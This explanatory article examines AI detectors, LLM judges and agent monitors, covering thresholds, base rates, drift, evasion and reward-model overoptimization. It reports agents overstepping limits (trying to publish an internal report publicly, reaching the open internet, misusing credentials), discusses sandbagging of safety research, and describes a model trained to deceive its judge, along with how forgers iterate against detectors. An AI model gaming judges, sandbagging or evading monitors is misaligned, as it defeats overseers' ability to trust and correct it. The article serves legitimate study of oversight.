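# The limits of using AI systems to police other AI systems' outputs

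## How one AI system checks another's output

AI systems now do much of the checking of other AI systems' output. Software estimates whether a photograph, a voice recording or an essay came from a person or from a model. Language models grade other language models' answers and monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer for minutes or hours with little supervision. Models do this work mainly because they can read every essay, transcript and log, which no staff could do. People disagree about how far to trust the results.

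One AI system, the generator, produces an output, and another, the checker, assesses it. A detector is a checker that estimates whether an image, recording or text came from AI. A judge is a language model that grades another model's answer, for instance as harmful or harmless. A monitor reviews an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong.

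### Four checkers at work

In early November 2026, an X account posted a video of an enormous worm rising from the sea behind a cruise ship. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Giant Sea Worm Emerging Behind Cruise Ship Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports results from two commercial detectors. Hive gave a 99.9% chance that AI had made at least part of the clip, while Sightengine's figure was 78%. The creature looked like the sandworm from the film *Dune*, and no established news outlet had reported such an event, so the verdict depended little on the detectors.

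In March, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile strike had killed or maimed him. Hive's detector gave the video a 96.9% likelihood of being AI-generated, and social media users spread the result as proof of his death. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* that comparison with other footage from the same café confirmed the video was real, and that a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background had apparently caused the error. The fact-checking site BOOM found that viewers who went through the video frame by frame also mistook ordinary compression flaws for traces of AI.

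More than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used an AI-text detector in the 2024–25 school year, according to a poll cited in NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). The story describes Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, whose teacher lowered her grade after a detector gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI to write a piece about the music she listens to. Ostovitz asked the teacher to try a different detector and got no reply. According to her mother, who met the teacher in November, the teacher no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI.

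Judges work mostly out of public view. Developers attack their own models to find inputs that make them misbehave, and in automated red-teaming another AI system does the attacking. This yields thousands of answers, and a judge usually decides which of them count as successful attacks, meaning that the model gave help it should have refused. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) examined this step on its own by applying eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, which two of Meta's Llama models had given under one automated attack. Judges also grade conduct more broadly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched a set of alignment tests called Petri in October 2025. In Petri, an "auditor" model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a judge then rates each transcript from 0 to 1 on scales such as deception and sycophancy.

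Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before most commands. In a setting called auto mode, a second model, the monitor, gives or withholds permission instead, and this has been the default for most subscribers since August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor reads the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes to run, but not the agent's own commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked the command and asked the user what to do next.

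### From a score to a verdict

Although these checkers differ, they all score each item and use a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. The threshold does as much as the score to determine what happens next, though people tend to argue about the score. The person who reads the score often chooses the threshold.

Ostovitz lost marks over a score of 30.76%. John Grady, a teacher in Ohio whom NPR also interviewed, runs every essay through a detector named GPTZero and looks further only when the likelihood of AI writing exceeds 50%. GPTZero's chief executive likewise says that text scoring below 50% is more likely human than not. Under Grady's rule, a score like Ostovitz's would not have led to any further checks. The results for the two videos also depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, Hive's scores would flag both the worm video and the Netanyahu video as AI-generated. A threshold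 of 98% would have cleared the Netanyahu video and still flagged the worm, but it would also have let through every fake that scored 97%. With a threshold of 80%, Sightengine would have passed the worm video as real.

Scores from different AI detectors are less comparable than they look. Turnitin, which many schools use, estimates how much of a text is AI-written, while GPTZero estimates how likely it is that AI wrote the text. The economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) point out in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that the same cut-off means something different on each detector, even when both are meant to measure the same thing.

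A checker can make two kinds of error. Here, guilty items are the ones the checker is looking for, such as forged videos, harmful answers or acts of sabotage, and all other items are innocent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the checker flags, and the miss rate is the share of guilty items that it lets through. Recall is the share of guilty items that it catches, so recall and the miss rate add up to 100%.

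Moving the threshold to reduce one of the two errors can increase the other, as an invented example shows. A detector scores ten essays from 0 to 100. The five written by pupils get 5, 10, 20, 35 and 60, and the five written by AI get 30, 55, 80, 90 and 97.

| Threshold | Pupils' essays flagged | False positive rate | AI essays missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
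| 50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 70 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The detector and its scores are the same in every row. Raising the threshold only trades false accusations for misses. No threshold eliminates both, because the scores of pupils' essays and AI essays overlap (one pupil's essay scored 60, and one AI essay scored 30).

Researchers commonly use AUROC to rate a detector without picking a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen item the detector should flag scores higher than a randomly chosen item it shouldn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ten essays form 25 pairs of one AI text and one pupil's text. The AI text scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. This measures how well the detector separates the two groups of essays, but doesn't determine which threshold to use.

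There are two common ways to set the threshold. One is to maximise recall minus the false positive rate, a quantity known as Youden's J. In the example, J is 60 percentage points in all three rows because it gives the two errors equal weight, so it cannot be used to choose between a row where two innocent pupils are accused and a row where none are. The other is what Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. The school, or whoever has to live with the consequences, first decides what false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%, and then sets each detector's threshold to stay under it. The detectors can then be compared by their recall.

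The effect of the threshold depends on how a checker spreads its scores. One judge in *What Counts as Attack Success* graded responses from 1 to 5. With the same responses and grades, the attack's success rate was 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10 but gave mostly zeros and tens, so changing the threshold barely affected its result.

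In a checker built on a language model, an instruction in plain English can set the threshold. The Anthropic monitor works in two stages. A quick first pass has the instruction to "err on the side of blocking", and a slower second pass reasons through only the cases that the first one flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first pass alone had a false positive rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding the second pass lowered the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, the same kind of trade-off as in the table.

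Whether it is better to tolerate more false alarms or more missed detections depends on what happens after an alarm. When the Claude Code monitor blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another route after one retry, but a wrong flag on an essay can lower a pupil's grade. Turnitin told NPR that avoiding false accusations matters more to it than catching all AI writing. A company that guards its production servers might reasonably have the opposite priority.

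### Why a better checker can give worse alarms

A teacher or security officer needs to know how likely a flagged item is to be a real violation. Calculating that requires both error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all items, flagged or not, that are violations.

Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays, 10% of them written by AI, and checks them with a detector that has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 90 of the 100 AI-written essays and 9 of the 900 human-written ones, so about 91% of the 99 flagged essays are AI-written.

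Now suppose a company runs a monitor over one million agent actions, of which 10 are sabotage. The monitor is better than the school's detector on both counts, with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It probably catches all 10 acts of sabotage, but it also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990 actions. The security team gets about 1,010 alarms, of which about 1% are correct.

The general formula, for the share of alarms that are correct, is

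$$\frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by recall divided by the false positive rate. For the school, that factor is 0.90/0.01, or 90, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:1. For the company, the factor is 0.99/0.001, or 990, so each flag is eleven times stronger as evidence. But the company's odds started at 1:99,999, so a flag raises them to only about 1:101.

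Better recall would hardly help the company, because even perfect recall would add only a tenth of a correct alarm. The share of alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, which would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand for half the alarms to be right.

AUROC does not reflect any of this because it does not depend on the base rate. If a checker outputs only yes or no, and a tie counts as half a win, its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of innocent items it does not flag. That average is 0.945 for the school's detector and 0.9945, close to the maximum of 1, for the company's monitor.

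Serious misconduct by AI agents seems to be rare in ordinary traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of logs from the company's internal coding agents over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That limits the true number of serious cases only if the monitor misses few of them. Rarity also makes the miss rate hard to measure. Anthropic had 10,000 real actions for measuring false positives but only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping for measuring misses, so one more missed case raises the miss rate by about two percentage points.

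The same detector can therefore be much more useful to a fact-checker, who submits clips that already look suspicious and so have a high base rate of fakes, than to a platform that scans every upload, where the base rate is far lower. A figure such as "96.9% likely" also depends on a base rate, if it means anything as a probability. If the makers had calibrated it on a collection in which half the videos were fake, it would overstate the chance of forgery wherever fakes are less common.

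Alarms can still be useful when only 1% of them are correct, because they reduce a million actions to about a thousand, which a person can read. A second check can take over part of that reading. Grady does roughly this when he follows up a flag by looking at how long the pupil spent on the essay and how many edits the pupil made. Suppose the company runs a second monitor, no better than the school's checker, on the 1,010 alarms alone. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it would leave about 9 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so nearly half would be correct. This works only if the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's. If the same odd-looking but harmless commands trigger both, most of the thousand false alarms will remain.

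### Four ways to fail

This arithmetic takes the error rates as given. In practice, someone measures them on one set of items and then uses the checker on another, where the rates can be worse for four reasons.

A detector may have nothing to detect, because the generator's output is so close to what people produce that no score could separate the two. Total variation distance measures this gap and is 0 when two distributions are identical. Drift is the accuracy a detector loses as generators change for reasons unrelated to it. In adaptation, somebody trains a generator against a checker, or deliberately changes the generator or their use of it to evade the checker. Errors can also be correlated, meaning that two models go wrong on the same items more often than they would by chance. A second checker may then repeat the first one's mistakes, or a checker may share the blind spots of the model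 it checks.

People disagree about how serious each of these four limits is for different kinds of AI checker, and whether anything can be done about it.

Drift and adaptation are easy to confuse because either can make a detector that did well in its test do badly a year later. Drift is change that would have happened even if the detector had never existed. For example, a company might bring out a video generator without the faint flicker of earlier ones because customers dislike flicker, and a detector that relied on flicker would get worse. Adaptation happens because of the detector, as when a forger reworks a clip until the detector passes it, or developers train a model in a way that penalises it whenever a monitor raises an alarm.

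A detector's maker can correct for drift by gathering samples from the new generator and retraining, and the repair holds until the next release. With adaptation, a person or a model trying to get past the detector can respond to the repair as well. Fresh samples from new generators will also reveal drift in testing, but they provide little evidence of how well a checker withstands deliberate evasion.

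Writers who don't use AI can also change their behavior in response to detectors. NPR reports that Ostovitz, who writes her own essays, now puts each one through several detectors before she hands it in and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to every assignment. Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race involving new language models, programs that disguise AI text, and users who change their habits. They therefore do not expect their measurements of detectors to stay accurate, and they propose routine public audits, similar to the stress tests regulators impose on banks, so that institutions can reset their thresholds before abuse becomes widespread.

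## The case for letting AI check AI

Few people who rely on AI checkers claim that the checkers are reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, argues for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. It acknowledges that this "is imperfect and allows some misbehavior to go unnoticed", but still recommends investing in it alongside existing safety methods. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls the use of monitors to stop an agent before it causes harm "a core approach". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places monitoring beside training for good behaviour, software that blocks some actions, and sandboxes (closed-off environments for agents to work in). On this view,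 a fallible checker is worth using if it adds something that the other safeguards lack.

### More output than anyone can read

In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases where its models had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review. Anthropic then used its own models, along with tools for examining a model's inner workings, to determine what had happened. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million, and 77 to read the flagged ones.

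People also review commands less carefully when almost all of them are harmless. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company's employees approve the commands that its coding agent proposes. Their review seems weak against even simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant to the task, which Anthropic attributes to low caution from rarely finding anything malicious. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. An AI monitor at least does not become less careful after checking many harmless commands.

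AI systems produce too much output for people to read, but that doesn't prove that a model can check it well, as an incident at Anthropic illustrates. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a classifier for biological risks did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on a system through which about 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations with Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces this to a setting that turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious chats. Anthropic later had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, review the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that had not come from deliberate testing and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

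Narrowing 133 million conversations to 62 is the strongest example of the argument from scale, because no other method could have done it in a reasonable time. But the conclusion that nobody misused the system depends on how often Sonnet 5 missed misuse.

### When checking is easier than producing

Checking some properties of a piece of work is much easier than doing the work. One rule for Anthropic's infrastructure code, for example, is that two particular machines must not be able to send each other network traffic. A change to that code may take days to write, but an automatic test can check in moments whether the traffic gets through. The test works however long the code is, and it catches a deliberate breach as easily as a careless one.

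Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing a task badly, is harder to detect than to do. A model that wanted to slow down safety research could easily write buggy code, spend too long on experiments or propose unpromising ones, and all of these look like ordinary incompetence. To recognise sandbagging, a checker would have to know how well the model could have done, which the output doesn't show. Anthropic could look for research areas in which a model does suspiciously badly, but the areas differ so much in difficulty that the company is not confident this would reveal sandbagging. It relies in part on a monitor finding the model's intentions in its written reasoning, but acknowledges that the model may not reason about sandbagging at all when the way to do it is obvious.

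So the argument holds for properties that a checker can determine from the output alone. It is a poor argument for detectors of AI text, because a person could have written the same words as a model. It supports using AI judges only for some tasks. A judge can easily tell whether a model refused a request, but deciding whether a set of technical instructions would work may take as much expertise as writing them.

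### The advantages of owning the generator

A teacher checking a suspicious essay usually has little besides the essay. The company that runs the model has logs of what the user asked and what the model did, and it can measure the model's internal activity while it works. It can also collect as many samples from the same source as it likes, which makes small statistical differences easier to find.

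In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that monitors that read an agent's chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions. Weak monitors watching strong agents improved when they had more computing time to reason, and they gained more from the extra time if they could read the agent's chain of thought.

The idea that the owner of a generator has the best detector goes back at least to *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a language model that wrote news articles to order, and then looked for the best way to tell its articles from real ones. A detector built from Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the strongest detector based on another model and 50% for guessing.

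Zellers and colleagues explained this by how such models write. A language model learns from human text, but when it generates an article it continues its own text, so small oddities accumulate. To limit this, programmers stop the model from choosing very unlikely words, which leaves the article with fewer of them than human writing has. A detector whose word probabilities are similar to the generator's can pick up both traces. The researchers saw this as a reason to release Grover publicly, since defenders would need it.

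Evidence against the broad version of the claim appeared within the year. When OpenAI released the largest version of its GPT-2 model in November 2019, it published a detector that identified GPT-2's text with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI had built it from RoBERTa, a model with a different design that is not made for generating text, and found that it did better than a detector of similar size built from GPT-2. In 2023 Mireshghallah and colleagues compared language models as detectors of other models' text and found that small ones often did best. On text from ChatGPT, a model with 125 million parameters had an AUROC of 0.81, while one with 6 billion scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. It made little difference whether the detector and the generator had learned from the same data. The commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested at the University of Chicago also came from companies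 that had not made the generators. Grover's lesson still holds only in that a detector's maker benefits from having plenty of samples from the generator, and anyone who can use the generator can collect those.

Anthropic now uses a related method for a different task, detecting misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only needs to write a few more words. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

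Those percentages measure agreement with another AI checker, so they would not reveal a kind of misuse that both overlook. Zhang and colleagues also report more direct evidence of self-assessment's value, which is that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Unlike Grover, self-assessment doesn't depend on the model recognising its own style. Claude already has the whole conversation, and a more capable model should understand it better.

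All these advantages require the developer to be able to see how the model is used, and to look. Anthropic wrote in February that it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers, beyond ordinary channels for reporting problems, and did not monitor use of the Claude versions it supplies for classified government work. The chain of thought may also become less informative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this view of a model's reasoning "fragile" in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on UK AISI's tests, that many of the properties monitors depend on are already weakening.

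### Keeping the checker current

In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) counter drift by making retraining a continuous contest. Some participants earn rewards for supplying new synthetic media and others for supplying detectors that recognise it. The organisers refresh the test material about every four hours. BitMind, which employs both authors, builds its commercial detector from the results.

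To measure the effect of this, they collected media from generators that an old version of the detector had never trained on, then ran successively newer versions on the same media. The AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The newer versions could have trained on material from those generators, so the gain measures the benefit of fresh samples and gives little evidence of how a detector handles a generator that nobody has sampled yet.

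BitMind tested its own product, but it published its test software and an unfavorable result. On a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, its video detector had an AUROC of 0.822 and caught only 24% of the fakes when the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate. A platform that scans every upload could hardly tolerate a higher rate of false positives, so even an up-to-date detector can miss about three in four fakes when used this way.

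Developers can improve a monitor built on a language model by swapping in their latest model, without retraining the monitor separately. Anthropic moved its internal monitor from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then Opus 4.5 as it deployed new agents, and describes the latest monitor as more effective than the earlier ones. But the agents also improved over that period, so a better monitor doesn't necessarily have a wider lead over the model it watches.

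### A chance of being caught

A checker that misses most violations can still discourage them. Suppose someone gains $G$ by getting away with a violation and loses $L$ if caught, and that the chance of being caught is $p$. The violation is a losing bet on average when

$$pL > (1-p)G$$

With a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain to deter someone. That may be realistic for a pupil who risks expulsion over one essay, but not for someone who posts fake videos from an anonymous account and can lose only the account.

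Monitoring is more likely to catch an AI system that misbehaves repeatedly. If each act has an independent 10% chance of being detected, the chance of catching the system at least once is 65% after ten acts and 96% after thirty. Independence is a strong assumption, because a monitor that overlooks a trick once will probably overlook it again. The chance also remains 10% if the system needs to act only once to achieve its aim.

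Anthropic argues that just "a handful of unambiguous detected sabotage attempts" could lead it to withdraw a model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. A model that sabotages often would therefore have to avoid detection nearly every time. The argument doesn't depend on the model fearing detection, and it is a good one for blatant, repeated sabotage. It is weaker where each act can pass for a mistake, because no single alarm is then unambiguous, and Anthropic says its follow-up investigations may not reliably catch subtle misbehaviour without conclusive evidence.

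### Monitors in production

According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally. Companies differ in what they let the monitor read. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor received everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. OpenAI's monitor therefore gets more evidence than the one in Claude Code's auto mode, but the agent also has more ways to mislead it.

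Coverage is easier to measure than accuracy, but the figures still depend on who measures it and what they count. In February, Anthropic's internal monitor ran on at least 10% of the code edits and commands of more than 90% of employees. It covers a larger share of actions than that because each check also reviews everything the agent did earlier in the session. OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review, intended partly to check how much the company monitored, by one employee from each of two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the system, as it stood up to 21 July, covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal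 agent traffic. Agent traffic is a broader category than coding, so both figures could be right, but the lower one comes from outsiders who had access to OpenAI's code.

After a monitor raises an alarm, other AI systems do most of the further checking. Anthropic's monitor raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model discarded common kinds of false alarm, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar sequence, with measurements of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation before people respond. Many of these checks happen after the agent has acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster monitoring could eventually let OpenAI check actions before they happen, as Claude Code's auto mode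 already does. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic added real-time monitoring after its agents reached live computer systems during tests.

Anthropic measured its internal monitor's recall on transcripts that contained known attacks:

| Test transcripts | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks with simulated tool results | 187 | 91% |
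| Simple attacks supplied by UK AISI | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by trainees at Apollo Research, a safety organisation | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions that staff edited to include sabotage | 5 | 100% |

The monitor caught all five cases in the most realistic test, which was also the smallest, but a monitor that caught only 55% of such cases would still catch all five about one time in twenty. These results apply only to the monitor that raises alarms. Anthropic had not tested the model that discards false alarms, or the whole process from the agent's action to the researcher's review, so an attack could trigger an alarm that never reaches a person.

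OpenAI found that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This is useful evidence, but employees presumably report the behaviour that is easiest to notice, so it doesn't show much about how well the monitor catches subtle cases.

No one can calculate from the February figures what share of Anthropic's 10,000 weekly alarms were correct. Neither its monitor nor its employees had found an action that would contribute significantly to the catastrophes the company considers, though agents very occasionally did lesser things, such as using login credentials in ways the user had not intended. So if only serious sabotage counts, no alarm had been confirmed. That could be because there was no serious sabotage, or because the monitor or the later filters missed it. In its own risk assessment, Anthropic rates monitoring and related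 safeguards as only moderate protection against five of the eight routes to catastrophe it analyses, and weak protection against the other three, which include the sandbagging of safety research.

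## The case that the checker loses in the end

Anthropic's modest ratings describe its monitoring as it stood in early 2026. Sceptics expect a checker that works today to do worse against the next generator, or against the next person who wants to get past it.

### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

On 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released a free classifier for AI-written text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the tool flagged 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones in a "challenge set" of English texts. A flag multiplied the odds of AI authorship by only about 2.9. At those rates, in a school where AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the classifier would have flagged 26 of those and 81 written by pupils, so about three out of four flags would have been wrong. OpenAI warned people not to base decisions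 mainly on the result, and on 20 July it withdrew the tool because of its "low rate of accuracy".

Universities had meanwhile adopted AI text detectors. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reports that Turnitin's detector had checked 65 million essays in three months. An Australian professor quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written* (2023) concluded that if OpenAI couldn't detect AI text, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin". That assumes the owner of a generator has the best detector, which the experience with GPT-2 had already called into question. OpenAI was also attempting the harder task of recognising text from many companies' models. The episode shows that one detector was poor, but the sceptics still need a reason to expect detectors in general to get worse.

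### Training generators to match human work

One reason to expect the checker to lose in the end is that training brings a generator's output closer to the human-made examples it learns from. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, which builds a detector into this training.

One network, the generator, turns random numbers into, say, images. A second, the discriminator, gives each image $x$ a score $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between them. The discriminator first sees a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts its parameters to score the real ones higher and the others lower. The generator then makes a new batch and adjusts its own parameters to raise the discriminator's scores. Both are playing for the same quantity, which the discriminator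 tries to increase and the generator to decrease:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real images and $p_{\text{gen}}$ that of generated ones. Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. Each image then contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$, and this is largest when

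$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The discriminator should give an image $x$ a score $D(x)$ of 3/4 if the image is three times as likely under the real distribution as under the generator's. High scores mark the images that the generator makes too rarely, so training it to make higher-scoring images moves it towards the real distribution. If it matches that distribution exactly, each image is as likely under one as under the other, so $D(x)$ is 1/2 everywhere and even the best possible discriminator can do no better than chance.

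Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point under conditions that real networks don't meet. The discriminator has to reach its optimum at every step, and the generator has to be able to represent any distribution. Both must also be able to update "directly in function space" (Goodfellow, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, 2017), which means changing the output for one input without affecting the others. Real networks have a limited number of parameters, and changing one affects many images at once, so training can settle short of the goal. Training the discriminator fully at each step would take too much computation, and with limited data it would overfit. The generator can also collapse into making a few kinds of image that fool the current discriminator, and that lack of variety is a detectable trace. A score of 1/2 from the trained discriminator doesn't prove that the images are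 perfect either, because a larger or differently built detector might still tell them from real ones.

Language models usually train without a discriminator, but they also learn to match human data. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved that the best possible detector gets worse as the total variation distance between human and AI text shrinks. The proof holds for any two distributions, but they call it an "assumption" that better language models shrink the distance. They support it with two experiments, one on small networks that learned artificial three-token sequences and one on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In both, larger models came closer to the data. To make the GPT-2 calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Merging words like this can hide differences but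 can't create them, so the distance between the full texts may not have fallen in the same way.

The best answer to the convergence argument is that companies don't sell models trained only to imitate human text. Developers train them further to be helpful assistants, which doesn't require them to write like a typical person. Convergence is more of a threat when someone trains a model specifically to imitate a person or group, a possibility that Sadasivan and colleagues also raise.

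### The forger moves second

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, consulted ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work. They expect the contest between video forgers and detectors to end when fakes no longer contain detectable traces, which had not happened when they wrote. But they describe a problem that arises much sooner, which is that making a detector more accessible also makes it easier for forgers to get around.

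A forger who can test fakes against the detector before publishing can keep trying until one passes. If a detector catches 99.9% of fakes and each attempt is independent, one will get through after about 1,000 attempts on average. Forgers without direct access still learn from how platforms respond. When a platform removes or labels a clip immediately, its maker learns exactly what the detector caught, while a delayed response reveals less. Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that every use of a detector makes it less likely to work in future, especially against opponents who can do original research. OpenAI said it could retrain its own classifier after successful attacks, but that "it is unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term".

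Leibowicz and colleagues propose limiting access to detectors. A few trusted organisations would reserve the strongest ones for media that could affect millions of people, and journalists would get weaker versions with a cap on queries. A thousand attempts from one account would then stand out. This is a reasonable defence against casual forgers, but it leaves small newsrooms with the worse tools and makes the public audits that Jabarian and Imas want much harder to run. It also does not address drift, since a secret detector does just as badly as a public one on new kinds of fake.

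Who moves last also depends on when someone needs the verdict. If a platform has to decide at upload, the forger moves last. A court can run next year's detector on this year's video, and the forger can't revise a file already in evidence. Anthropic had the same advantage when it used a newer model to review a year of its contractors' conversations.

### When the score becomes the target

Checkers also help to train the models they check. Developers often use a reward model, a checker trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

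Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It supplied 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. As the proxy score climbed, the gold score rose at first, then fell.

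One of their methods, best-of-$n$, has the model write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

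For the gold score to fall like this, the proxy must be systematically wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length even where extra length no longer helps. Random error wouldn't produce such a fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scorers would partly mean picking lucky errors, but the gold score would still rise, just more slowly than the proxy score.

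Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage, and Gao and colleagues also recommend retraining the reward model periodically on fresh human feedback. The difficulty is how much data this takes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

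$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far, in KL divergence, the developer lets the model move. Going much beyond $K = \log M$ risks over-optimisation. To double the safe distance, a developer therefore has to square the amount of data, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a million.

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that stronger ones might break the pattern. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, found something close to what Gao's team had feared. They used a large language model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to agree with it. Every model trained against a small judge that scored without reasoning first ended up with high scores from that judge and falling scores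 from the gold judge, and using larger judges only delayed this.

When judges reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's marks rose too, but the model the researchers examined most closely, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, had learned to write answers that deceived the gold judge. It did so consistently across the 100 or so examples they inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to rule out the deception didn't work. The same answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. In a creative-writing benchmark, it preferred them to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Models built from two other starting points did less well on that benchmark, so the result may not be typical. But it undermines the obvious safeguard of getting a second opinion from a stronger judge.

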